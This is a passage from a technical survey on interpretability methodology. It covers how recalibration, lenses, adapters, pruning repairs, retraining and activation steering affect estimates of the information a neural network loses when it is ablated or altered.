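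The rise in refinement error can exceed the rise in recalibrated loss, because a difference between two upper bounds is not itself an upper bound. The excess is at most the miscalibration that the correction left in the original network. Comparing recalibrated losses overstates the missing information when temperature scaling works better on the original network than on the altered one, as in the second row, and can understate it when temperature scaling works better on the altered network.

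An unmodified pretrained language model is a steady baseline on ordinary text, because fitting a temperature barely changes its loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted temperatures to 45 public models from four families, with between 7 million and 73 billion parameters, and scored them on recent web pages. The largest improvement was about 0.04 percent of the loss, and for several models the temperature slightly increased the loss. If a temperature removes a large part of an ablated model's loss on similar text, the ablation almost certainly caused the miscalibration. It is unsafe to assume that the original needs no correction when it has been fine-tuned, or when a score compares only two chosen names.

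Even these models had some errors that a temperature could not correct. For Pythia-70M, vector scaling lowered the held-out loss by 0.0036 bits per byte of text, only a third of one percent of the model's loss, while a temperature gave no useful improvement.

Berta and colleagues give indirect evidence that the measure is useful despite its bias. When they used the loss after temperature scaling, instead of the raw loss, to decide when to stop training image classifiers, the final networks usually had a lower loss on new images. Their results on tabular data were similar for larger datasets and noisier for small ones. All of these networks were intact, so the experiments don't establish how tight the bound is after an ablation.

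### How richer corrections overfit

A richer correction might help in the loose rows of the table, but each added parameter requires more data. In a standard large-sample approximation, fitting k parameters to n independent predictions adds about k/(2n) nats to the loss on fresh data. Fitting one temperature on 1,000 prompts therefore adds about 0.0005 nats. Vector scaling over 50,000 tokens has 100,000 parameters, so it would need about 100 million predictions to keep the added loss that low.

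The same errors look like an improvement on the fitting data. A researcher who fits and scores on the same prompts will therefore overestimate calibration error and underestimate refinement error, and this bias grows with the number of parameters.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a neural network with 256 hidden units to the outputs of seven Pythia models. On four of them, it raised the held-out loss by 0.091 to 0.246 bits per byte. The worst case was Pythia-70M, whose loss rose by more than a fifth. The same design had worked on their own character-level models, which predict one of only 256 bytes. For a vocabulary of 50,000, it has about 26 million parameters.

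Held-out validation prevented this damage. When the researchers used separate texts to choose between the neural correction and no correction, they left five of the seven models uncorrected. In a later test, they gave the correction 32 hidden units, penalised large departures from temperature scaling and fitted it on more texts. This version lowered the loss of all 45 public models, but only slightly.

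The identity above holds for any correction chosen without looking at the test set. A researcher can therefore try temperature scaling, a scale and shift, and a more flexible correction, select one on validation data, and still report an upper bound. If the more flexible correction clearly beats temperature scaling on fresh data, temperature scaling left some calibration error uncorrected. Otherwise, either no calibration error remained or there was too little data to find it.

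### Calibration under perturbed inputs

Recalibration for explanations is most developed for changes to a network's inputs. Many methods explain an image classifier by hiding parts of an image, for example by setting them to zero, and measuring how the prediction changes. Hiding these parts can miscalibrate the classifier's confidence, much as an unnatural activation can.

*Calibrate to Interpret* (Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy, 2022) is an early study of the link between calibration and explanations. They fitted two corrections to image classifiers on clean images and compared the explanations before and after. The corrections were temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration, which has the form of matrix scaling. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, either correction reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 20 percent to between 4 and 5 percent.

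The explanations improved most for two methods that use only the classifier's scores. After calibration, deleting the pixels that these methods marked as important made the score fall faster, relative to its starting value. Dirichlet calibration often had the larger effect, which Scafarto and colleagues attribute to its ability to change the predicted class. That makes the result harder to interpret, because the explanations before and after calibration may be for different predictions.

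Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, object that calibration on clean images is the wrong target, since the explanation depends on predictions for perturbed images. They start from the predictive power of a set U of input features, which is how much the loss falls when the model sees those features compared with when it sees none. If f_U is the model's output with everything outside U replaced, and f_∅ is its output with everything replaced, they prove that

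predictive power of U = KL(P_Y‖f_∅) + I(f_U;Y) − CE(f_U)

The first term is the baseline bias, the divergence of the fully perturbed prediction from the overall answer frequencies. The second is the information the output carries about the answer, and CE in the third is the calibration error. The result follows from decomposing both losses into calibration and refinement error and subtracting.

Suppose the classifier always assigns "John" a probability of 99 percent when given nothing, and behaves like network A when given U. The baseline bias is 1.61 nats, the information is 0.37 and the calibration error is 0.55, so the predictive power is 1.61 + 0.37 − 0.55 = 1.43 nats. Information is only about a quarter of the predictive power. If the model were perfectly calibrated under every perturbation, the bias and the calibration error would both be zero, and predictive power would equal information.

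The formula assumes that the fully perturbed output is independent of the answer. Replacing every feature with zero or its mean guarantees this. Decker and colleagues also test blurring, which may not guarantee it because a blurred image keeps some of the original picture.

The ReCalX method fits one temperature for each level of perturbation. It divides the share of hidden features, from 0 to 100 percent, into equal bins. For each bin, it takes 200 validation examples, perturbs each one ten times at that level, and chooses the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the resulting 2,000 inputs. When an explanation method later hides some features, ReCalX applies the temperature for that level. The level depends only on how much is hidden, so the correction adds no information about the image. Using more than about ten bins brought little further benefit.

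The table gives the highest calibration error, in nats, across perturbation levels for image classifiers with hidden regions set to zero. Decker and colleagues measured it on at least 5,000 unseen examples.

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature fitted on clean images | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
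| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

The temperature fitted on clean images made the problem worse for the ViT, a vision transformer. This can happen if a model is slightly underconfident on clean images but overconfident on damaged ones, because the temperature then sharpens predictions that are already overconfident. Fitting the temperature on clean images helped the other three models, but much less than ReCalX did. ReCalX's gains varied more on tabular data, where one network's worst error on a credit dataset fell only from 0.083 to 0.077.

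Better calibration also changed which features looked important. Decker and colleagues ranked the features of several tabular datasets, removed the top ones, retrained the model and measured the rise in loss. On electricity data, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33 percent with the ReCalX ranking and by 24 percent with the original ranking, so the features ReCalX ranked highest were harder to replace. But because the test retrains the model, it shows more directly which features contain information about the answer than which ones the original model used.

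Decker and colleagues also offer a guarantee for explanations of single predictions. Let φ be the list of importance scores for d features, and φ\* the list that a perfectly calibrated model would give. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/d) · ‖φ − φ\*‖² ≤ 2 · CE_max + √(8 ln(1/δ))

where CE_max is the highest calibration error under any perturbation. At δ = 0.05, the second term is about 4.9, and no amount of calibration or data reduces it. Now take Shapley values, a standard importance score that averages how much a feature changes the predicted probability when added to different sets of other features. Each score lies between −1 and 1, so two scores differ by at most 2 and the left-hand side can never exceed 4. The guarantee is therefore true of any two lists of Shapley values, however badly calibrated the model. The second term drops below 4 only when δ exceeds 0.135, and even at δ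 = 0.5 it is about 2.4. The case for ReCalX rests on the theorem about predictive power and on the experiments.

### Networks altered from the inside

The theorem about predictive power carries over to internal ablations if U is a set of intact components instead of visible features, and if ablating all the others gives an output that doesn't depend on the prompt. A temperature fitted to the intact network may not suit the ablated one, so each intervention needs its own temperature, just as each perturbation level does in ReCalX. Even single attention heads differ in how they affect confidence. Most heads make GPT-2 small more overconfident, while the negative heads that *Copy Suppression* describes make it less overconfident.

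A single temperature can recalibrate a network when part of an image is hidden, but it is less certain to work after an internal ablation. Hiding part of an image leaves every layer working as trained, whereas an internal ablation can bias the output towards one token, rescale the logits more on some prompts than on others, or pass incoherent values to later layers.

Khan and Tiwari (2026) come close to a direct test in *Sirius-Tiamat*. They studied Laya, a 28-layer text model that reads a text, a question and several named options, and gives each option a probability. To find out how far they could shrink it, they deleted layers without retraining. Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, this amounts to zeroing all the attention heads and MLP blocks in those layers. They then fitted one temperature on eight of their nine sets of synthetic questions, used it to correct the ninth,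 and repeated this for every set.

| What was removed | Decisions changed | ECE before | Fitted temperature | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 6 layers | 0.7% | 39.2% | 0.24 | 2.8% |
| Top 8 layers | 2.4% | 55.5% | 0.09 | 2.5% |
| Top 10 layers | 5.1% | 59.6% | 0.03 | 4.9% |
| Top 12 layers | 40.6% | 34.8% | 0.02 | 28.4% |
| A quarter of the attention heads | 27.4% | 13.4% | 0.68 | 7.8% |

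With six layers removed, the model chose almost exactly the same options as before, but with far too little confidence. Dividing its logits by a temperature of 0.24 raised its confidence by making them about four times as large. Fitting the temperature to the original model's probabilities, which requires no answer key, worked nearly as well and gave an ECE of 3.6 percent.

By contrast, deleting only the lowest layer cut accuracy from 87 to 30 percent but raised the ECE by just 3 percentage points, because the model's confidence fell to match its lower accuracy.

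Comparing the corrected six-layer deletion with the uncorrected intact model, which had an ECE of 5.9 percent, is unfair and makes the deletion appear better calibrated. The fifth step of the procedure prevents this comparison. In a separate test, Khan and Tiwari corrected both the intact model and the models with deleted layers using isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve to the confidence scores. The intact model then reached an ECE of 2.2 percent, and several models with deleted layers reached between 0.9 and 1.6 percent. Relabelling the confidence scores could therefore recover almost all the calibration lost by deleting layers.

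Temperature scaling helped less in the last two rows. Removing a quarter of the heads throughout the network is closer to what interpretability researchers do, and temperature scaling removed less than half of the resulting ECE. When a quarter of the neurons in the MLP blocks were removed, it reduced the ECE only from 15.9 to 13.3 percent. The fitted temperature in that case was 1.73, so this ablation made the model overconfident, whereas the others had made it underconfident. The ECE that remains in these two cases is still miscalibration, so the loss after temperature scaling would be only a loose bound on the missing information and shouldn't all be counted as such.

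Khan and Tiwari report ECE and not cross-entropy, so their results don't measure how much information the deletions removed. One finding suggests that some information was lost even where the decisions held up. With the top eight layers deleted, the model's highest probability was a poor guide to which of its answers differed from the full model's. It was lower for a changed answer than for an unchanged one 64 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The full model's margin between its top two options ranked them correctly 90 percent of the time. Saving the log-probabilities and computing the loss after temperature scaling for both models would measure the difference.

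A temperature fitted on one kind of prompt can worsen calibration on another. When Khan and Tiwari applied the temperature from the synthetic sets to 800 questions from public benchmarks, the ECE of the model without its top six layers rose from 7.5 to 9.0 percent. The intact model was badly overconfident on those questions, and deleting the layers had partly corrected this by flattening its output. Models also differ in how many layers they can lose. Across all questions, deleting six layers changed 3.7 percent of Laya's decisions but 21.4 percent of those of a similar model built on a different encoder.

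*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses mean ablation and steering to correct the confidence that a model states in words, rather than correcting the output to measure what an intervention did. Both interventions improved calibration, and steering gave finer control because it removes only one direction from the activation. Unlike temperature scaling and other output corrections, these interventions are not limited to the information in the output. The paper compares the two approaches but presents its interventions as a complement to output correction, not as a better calibration method.

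## Deeper repairs and the point where they become relearning

Output corrections can use only the probabilities an altered network produces. A repair inside the network can also use its activations, so it may recover information that never reaches the output. The smallest repair is an affine map (a matrix and an offset) from a middle layer to the output. Larger repairs add small adapters to the later layers, fine-tune the whole network or retrain it from scratch. The more a repair can change the network, the more likely it is to learn a new way of getting the answer instead of restoring the old one.

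The earlier two-bit network outputs "John" when the bits b₁ and b₂ match. Once the component that checks for a match is removed, no linear readout of the bits can bring the loss below 0.693. Suppose we add two neurons that compute max(0, b₁ − b₂) and max(0, b₂ − b₁). Their sum is 0 when the bits match and 1 when they differ, so a readout of the sum brings the loss close to zero. But the ablated network had kept only the bits, so the new neurons are computing the comparison again in place of the missing component.

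Any sufficiently flexible repair can relearn an ability that the altered network had lost. If the activations it takes as input still identify the prompt, it can learn to compute anything computable from the prompt. Recovery alone therefore doesn't show that the altered network had kept the ability. Retraining from scratch is the extreme case. It discards every weight, so the loss it reaches depends on the inputs, the architecture and the training, not on anything the altered network had learned.

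### Affine maps from a middle layer

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It cuts a model off at a middle layer and sends the stream vector h straight to the final normalization and the unembedding matrix W:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) · W

This amounts to zero-ablating everything the later layers would have added. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured the damage in GPT-Neo-2.7B, using a version of the lens that keeps the model's last layer. They averaged the lens's probabilities over many tokens and compared the result with the model's own average output. The KL divergence between the two averages was around 4 to 5 bits (2.8 to 3.5 nats) at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the average outputs of a small and a large Pythia model.

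Because KL divergence is convex, the divergence between two averages can't exceed the average calibration error. At least 2.8 nats of the lens's divergence from the model at those layers is therefore miscalibration. A researcher who relied on the logit lens without correcting for this would greatly underestimate what the middle layers contain.

The tuned lens adds a fitted map for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A·h + b)

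The offset b replaces the later layers' combined contribution with a constant, as optimal ablation would. The matrix A corrects for differences in how layers represent the same features. Belrose and colleagues freeze the model and fit A and b on about 66 million tokens by minimising the KL divergence from the model's final output. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and much less bias. In *Jump to Conclusions* (2023), Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues independently found that linear maps to the final layer make predictions from the middle layers more accurate.

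In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the logit lens scored 0.002 on geography questions at the last layer of a Qwen model, and the tuned lens scored 0.576. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, fitting the lens raised the score from 0.260 to 0.698.

An affine map can't compute whether two bits match, so a good score shows that the layer holds the prediction in a form that needs only a linear translation, but not that the model can use it in that form. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* also used each lens to choose the layer at which to steer Gemma-2-2B. On analogies and arithmetic, the layer chosen with the logit lens was the best one. The layers chosen with the tuned lens were two or three away, and steering there achieved 8 percent of its best effect on analogies and −2 percent on arithmetic. Across five task families, the logit lens gave the best or nearly the best layer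 on four, and the tuned lens on one.

Belrose and colleagues checked more directly whether the lens and the model depend on the same information. They searched layer 18 of Pythia-410M for the directions that most affect the tuned lens, replaced the activation along each with its mean, and measured how much the outputs of the lens and the model changed. The effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. At that layer, at least, the tuned lens seems to rely on features that the model also uses.

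Li and Janson built a lens with fewer fitted parameters than the tuned lens. At the last token, it replaces the output of each later attention layer with an optimal constant and leaves the MLP blocks running. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, so applying the lens from the middle of the model requires about 38,000 fitted parameters, compared with 2.6 million for a single layer of the tuned lens. The new lens's divergence from the model fell below 0.01 around layer 35, while the tuned lens's stayed above that at every layer. The new lens's output also responded to interventions more like the model's output did, in both size and direction.

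The low divergence shows that by layer 35 the last token's stream already contains almost all the information the model will need from earlier tokens. The remaining MLP blocks still transform that stream, so the result doesn't show that the prediction is already formed at layer 35. But those blocks are the model's own, so there is much less reason to suspect that the repair has learned a computation the model never performs.

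### Adapters around a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each dictionary vector stands for one recognisable concept. The reconstruction is imperfect, so replacing the original activation with it raises the network's loss.

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) left the autoencoder fixed and adapted the model instead. They replaced the output Wx of each weight matrix with Wx + ABx, where A and B are thin matrices, and trained only A and B to match the original model's predictions. Training adapters in the layers after the autoencoder on 15 million tokens closed 30 to 55 percent of the loss gap in Gemma 2 models. Adapting only the next layer gave 88 percent of the improvement from adapting all of them.

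The position of the adapters affects what this recovery means. The autoencoder replaces the entire stream, so later layers receive only its reconstruction. By the data processing inequality, any information about the prompt that adapters in those layers recover must already have been in the reconstruction. When a single attention head is ablated, however, the streams it read are still there, and a later adapter could learn to compute from them what the head computed.

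Adapters placed before the autoencoder weaken the test because they can change its input. Karvonen (2025) warns in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* that, with some types of autoencoder, these adapters can lower the loss by making the autoencoder use more dictionary vectors at a time, which loosens the sparsity restriction under study.

Karvonen instead fine-tuned the autoencoder on 25 million tokens to reduce a mix of reconstruction error and divergence from the original model's output. This closed 20 to 50 percent of the loss gap. A rank-2 adapter, which can change each weight matrix along only two directions, achieved more than half of that gain. A low-rank linear map placed after the autoencoder achieved about 60 percent of the gain, but added almost nothing after fine-tuning. Karvonen concludes that the different repairs fix the same simple error. Such a small change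 has little room to relearn a language model's abilities, so this is good evidence of a repair in the strict sense. Fitting a temperature first would show whether part of the error was just misplaced confidence.

The damage grows quickly when researchers insert several autoencoders at once. Chen, Engels and Tegmark found that inserting five raised the loss of Llama-3.1-8B to almost 10 nats. Always predicting the overall token frequencies would give a lower loss, so some of the loss must be calibration error. With seven autoencoders, the adapters reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78.

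The adapters lowered the average loss, but in a test on 15 million tokens they made it worse on 37 percent of them. They also changed the models' behaviour when they ran without the autoencoder. The adapted Gemma-2-2B scored 56.0 percent on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, compared with 55.0 for the original. The adapted Gemma-2-9B fell from 70.0 to 68.8 percent on the knowledge test MMLU. These differences are small, but they show that the adapters did more than undo the damage.

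Autoencoders with similar losses can still have different internal features. Karvonen compared the fine-tuned autoencoders with others trained on the mixed objective throughout. Their losses were close, but the second group did notably worse on several tests of how cleanly the dictionary separates concepts.

### Fine-tuning after layer removal

Deleting whole layers does more damage. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models*, traced some of this damage to a mismatch in the size of activations, since the layer after the gap receives values on a different scale from those it received in training. They rotated the stream to spread out the massive activations, then rescaled each entry by its average size ratio, measured on 128 sentences. With five layers missing, the patched LLaMA-3-8B kept 94.15 percent of its question-answering performance,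 against 90.84 percent for the best earlier method. Training the patch on 5,000 samples raised this only to 95.16 percent. The untrained patch can't have relearned anything, because its numbers come from the sizes of activations and not from any answers.

General fine-tuning is harder to interpret. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the block of layers whose input and output were most alike, and "healed" the model by training adapters on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. Without healing, the loss rose fairly abruptly as more layers were removed, reaching the level of uniform guessing, which is 10.4 nats for Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Healing made the rise slow and steady, even when Llama-2-70B had lost 80 percent of its layers.

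Accuracy on MMLU didn't recover in the same way. As more layers were removed, it stayed nearly flat and then dropped to chance, at about 45 to 55 percent of layers for Llama 2 models and 20 percent for Qwen models. Healing delayed this drop only slightly. Scores on GSM8K's maths problems fell with any amount of pruning. A model can therefore have a good average loss on web text and still have completely lost a particular ability.

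Gromov and colleagues argue that healing repairs the join between layers and adds no knowledge. Their main evidence is that a cruder method, which removes the deepest layers except the last, did much worse than the careful method before healing but almost as well afterwards. *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* (2024) reports a similar result at 25 percent pruning, where removing the last layers and then fine-tuning beat the next-best selection method by an average of 5.3 percent over four models.

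Relearning would produce the same pattern. If training can rebuild whatever the missing layers did, it matters less which layers are missing. The failure of MMLU scores to recover is better evidence for Gromov and colleagues' view, since it suggests that this amount of general text can't replace lost knowledge. But it provides little evidence about more common skills, such as grammar, which the model has many chances to relearn from the web text. In either case, performance after healing is a poor guide to which layers the original model relied on.

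More focused training can recover more. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from three models, then fine-tuned all the remaining weights on solutions that the original models generated for GSM8K's training problems. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K's test problems.

| Model | Original | Pruned | After fine-tuning, at best |
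|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | not given | 11.3% |

Llama's gain of 50 points could mean that the pruned model had kept much of its ability, or that it had relearned how to solve such problems. The shortfall of 28 points is just as ambiguous, because a better repair might have succeeded. A failed repair, like temperature scaling, therefore gives only an upper bound on the missing information, and Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that full recovery is impossible. They also tested a 4-billion-parameter model whose developers had removed half of Llama's layers and trained the remaining network on about 94 billion more tokens. After further fine-tuning, it solved 23.9 percent of the problems, about half as many as the original.

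To find out what had gone wrong, they removed one layer at a time and looked only at the first token of the answer to questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" Removing certain middle layers of Llama sharply reduced both accuracy and the log-probability of the correct token. Because accuracy fell too, misplaced confidence can't be the whole explanation. Average loss can easily hide such damage. Belrose and colleagues found that deleting any single layer of Pythia-6.9B except the first barely changed perplexity.

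### Retraining from scratch

Researchers have mostly used retraining to judge explanations of image classifiers. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The test replaces the pixels that an explanation marks as most important with the mean colour in every training and test image, then trains a new network on the modified training images. If accuracy falls sharply, the explanation had found informative pixels.

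One argument for retraining comes from an experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. A standard classifier was right on 76.68 percent of the original images. Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels reduced the same network's accuracy to 0.5 percent, but a retrained network reached 63.53 percent. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed mostly because it couldn't process such unusual images.

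But the retrained network may rely on features that the original did not use. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR therefore tests which features matter in the dataset more than how a particular model works. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model, but reply that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original too. If accuracy does not fall, however, the original may still have relied on those pixels, because others may contain the same information.

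Their own artificial dataset illustrates the problem. Each example has 16 features:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The task is to predict whether z is positive. The noise η affects all 16 features, ε is separate noise for each feature, and a is nonzero for only four features. Hooker and colleagues treat a ranking that puts the other twelve first as the worst possible. Removing features in that order quickly ruins the original linear model, while a retrained model performs well until removal reaches the four informative features. They count this in favor of retraining, because it exposes the bad ranking.

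But the original model does use those twelve features. Its least-squares weights are proportional to

a − d · (d·a) / (‖d‖² + 0.01)

This is generally nonzero where a is zero. The twelve features reveal the shared noise, which is about ten times as large as the signal, and the model uses them to subtract it from the other four. Without them, the noise remains and accuracy falls. A retrained model can instead cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another. The test without retraining therefore correctly shows that the original model relies on the twelve features, while ROAR correctly shows how accurate a retrained model can be without them.

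### Safeguards against relearning

The simplest precaution against relearning is to limit the number of fitted parameters. This is convincing when the lost ability is complex and the repair is tiny, as with Karvonen's rank-2 adapter. It fails when the ability is simple enough for a few parameters to rebuild. For example, the repair to the two-bit network completely rebuilds the missing component with fewer than ten parameters.

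Limiting the training data has the same weakness, since the two-bit network has only four possible inputs, but the idea behind it is sound. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning that elicits an ability latent in a model from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. Both can start from the same performance, so the paper proposes measuring how many bits of information about the task the parameters gain during training. Eliciting a latent ability may take very little data.

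Researchers can plot the recovered loss against the amount of training instead of reporting a single figure, which partly depends on when training stopped. The adapters that Chen, Engels and Tegmark trained were still improving after 15 million tokens, so their 30 to 55 percent recovery is not a fixed property of the damage.

A researcher can test the repair by applying it, with the same data, to a control network that can't have kept the ability, such as one with random weights in the relevant layers. If the control recovers just as well, the repair is supplying the ability. This test detects the two-bit case, because the new neurons work equally well whatever the rest of the network has learned, provided the bits still reach them.

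The control has already changed how researchers read some results. Belrose and colleagues used each lens to translate weight matrices into lists of tokens and scored how closely related the tokens in each list were. For one set of attention matrices in a small Pythia model, the tuned lens raised the score from 0.116 to 0.167, but it also raised the score of randomly shuffled matrices from 0.070 to 0.116. Shuffled matrices thus scored as high with the tuned lens as real ones did with the unfitted lens. The advantage of real over shuffled matrices grew only from 0.047 to 0.051.

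Hooker and colleagues compared each explanation with a random choice of pixels, retraining the network in both cases. Three common methods did worse than random, although all three had seemed to find important pixels when the network was not retrained.

Random damage is a fair comparison only if it leaves the repair with similar information to work with. Randomising an early layer may scramble the prompt so badly that no repair could succeed, which would make recovery in the real experiment look more impressive than it is. Removing randomly chosen heads may do so little harm that there is nothing to repair. Matching the randomly damaged network to the experimental one on recalibrated loss is better than matching on raw loss, because two networks with the same raw loss may differ in that one is miscalibrated and the other lacks information. Even with equal recalibrated losses, their activations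 may contain different information.

Researchers can also prevent a repair from learning the thing they want to test for. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) examines why the tuned lens so often predicts common words from early layers. The lens might have learned to favour them in training, so the researchers trained one while blocking updates for the token "the". That token was still the second most frequent prediction in early layers, which suggests that the preference comes from the layers themselves. For an ablated network, the equivalent would be to fit the repair on text unrelated to the task and then test it on the task. If the ability returned, the repair could not have learned it from examples of the task, though it might have learned a more general skill that the task requires.

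## Whether steering removes ability or shifts confidence

Researchers steer a network to change its output, so a change in output doesn't prove damage. In the earlier example, a "Love" minus "Hate" vector turned the continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult into a compliment. The loss on the original continuation has to rise if the steering works, but it would also rise if the vector had ruined the model's grammar.

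The KL divergence from the unsteered model mixes the two in the same way. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) describes a method that chooses the largest steering strength that keeps this divergence below a threshold. The threshold prevents gross damage, but it restricts the intended change just as much. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) instead measures the cross-entropy of the steered text under the unsteered model, and allows for the intended change by first giving that model a system prompt for the desired behaviour. But a vector that only sharpened the output could improve the score, because the steered model would pick likely words more often.

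A better test uses tasks that steering should not affect, such as arithmetic when the vector makes text more cheerful, so that any change is a side effect. The researcher can compare accuracy, raw loss and recalibrated loss with those of the unsteered network. If raw loss rises while accuracy and recalibrated loss hold steady, the vector has probably only shifted the network's confidence. If recalibrated loss rises too, either the output has lost information or the correction was too simple to remove all the miscalibration.

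### How an added vector changes the output

An added vector changes both the direction and the length of the residual stream. If the stream gets longer, the final normalization shrinks every other contribution. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives this effect for a single very large activation of size A, which multiplies the other activations by about 1/√(1 + A²/E), where E is the sum of their squares.

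The earlier stream has length 5, with 3 units along the direction that separates "John" from "Mary" and 4 units that don't affect the logits. Suppose it gives a logit gap of 2.20 in favour of the preferred name, and that name is correct on 90 percent of prompts. On every prompt, we then add to the stream a vector that is mostly perpendicular to both parts but has a fifth of its length in the "John" direction.

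At strength 5, the answer part grows from 3 to 4 on prompts where the network favours "John", but the length grows to 7.48, so the normalized answer part falls from 0.6 to 0.53. On the "Mary" prompts, the normalized answer part moves from −0.6 to −0.30. A positive gap in the table favours "John".

| Strength | Gap, "John" prompts | Gap, "Mary" prompts | Accuracy | Raw loss | After temperature scaling | After scale and shift |
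|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | −2.20 | 90% | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 1.96 | −1.10 | 90% | 0.362 | 0.342 | 0.325 |
| 10 | 1.56 | −0.34 | 90% | 0.458 | 0.416 | 0.325 |
| 20 | 1.21 | 0.18 | 50% | 0.576 | 0.571 | 0.325 |
| Infinite | 0.73 | 0.73 | 50% | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The output first becomes flatter, with a growing bias towards "John". At strength 15, the bias cancels the network's preference on the "Mary" prompts, and beyond that the network always ranks "John" first. Accuracy drops to 50 percent, but the two kinds of prompt still produce different gaps, so scaling and shifting the gaps recovers the original loss. The output loses the information completely only when the vector overwhelms everything else. A real network would probably lose some of it earlier, because later layers compute with the steered stream.

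Steering can also sharpen the output. Adding a vector that cancels the 4 units that have no effect on the logits gives the same result as ablating them. The gap grows to 3.66 and the loss rises to 0.392, but applying a single temperature reverses this.

The same strength can be mild at one layer and extreme at another, because activations tend to grow longer from layer to layer (*Angular Steering*, 2025). *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore states strength as a fraction of the activation's length and tests values from 0 to 1. On that scale, a strength of 5 in the table would be 1.

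### Steering strength and loss on ordinary text

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified language model without normalization. Their steering vector is the average activation on texts that express a concept minus the average on texts that don't. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z after the first kind of text minus its average after the second. Steering with strength α then changes the probabilities to

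p′(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(α·M(z))

For small α, the cross-entropy on the training data rises by about ½α² times the average variance of M(z) under the model's predictions. Because variance is never negative, Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance.

In this model, however, the degradation is entirely calibration error. Steering adds the same α·M(z) to a token's logit on every prompt, so subtracting it restores the original output exactly. Adjusting the temperature generally can't do this, for the same reason it can't undo the effect of a token frequency neuron.

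Real transformers do normalize the stream, and for these the researchers prove that the logits approach values that depend only on the steering vector as the strength grows (last row of the table). In their measurements on a million tokens of web text, the loss of steered models was U-shaped around zero strength and levelled off at large positive and negative strengths. Once the output no longer depends on the prompt, it contains no information about the next token. At moderate strengths, the raw loss doesn't show how much of the rise comes from missing information.

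Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, varied the direction and length of activations separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They rotated each activation to a fixed angle from the steering direction, then rescaled it. Under strong steering, a modest increase in length cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 with little change in the steering effect. This corresponds to a reduction of up to 0.59 nats in raw loss, some of which may come from better calibration.

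Rescaling an activation doesn't change the relative size of its features, and later layers normalize their input anyway. This counts against the suggestion that a longer activation leaves more room for features other than the steered concept. The extra length should mainly give less weight to whatever those layers add.

### Which side effects could come from confidence

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of side effects in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, comparing 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and up to 500 concepts. A language model rated how clearly each response expressed the concept, on a scale from 0 to 2. Eleven other scores covered fluency, relevance to the instruction, knowledge, mathematics, safety and social bias. The researchers expressed the decline in each of these eleven scores as a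 share of its possible range, then averaged the declines.

One of the strongest methods, A-PSR, learns a direction at every layer and varies the steering strength from token to token. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. No activation steering method beat a written instruction on concept expression without causing larger side effects. This result held for over 99.8 percent of a million random weightings of the eleven scores, and for about 90 percent when the weightings heavily favoured a few scores.

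Yang and colleagues did not measure calibration, but their scoring methods show which drops in score a change in confidence could explain. They compared the logits of the candidate answers for MMLU (a knowledge test), SuperGLUE (a set of language tests), BBQ (a bias test) and TruthfulQA. Rescaling these logits doesn't change which answer ranks first, so overconfidence or underconfidence alone can't explain a drop in MMLU accuracy. The drop could still come from a constant push towards one option, such as "A", which is a calibration error that an offset would correct.

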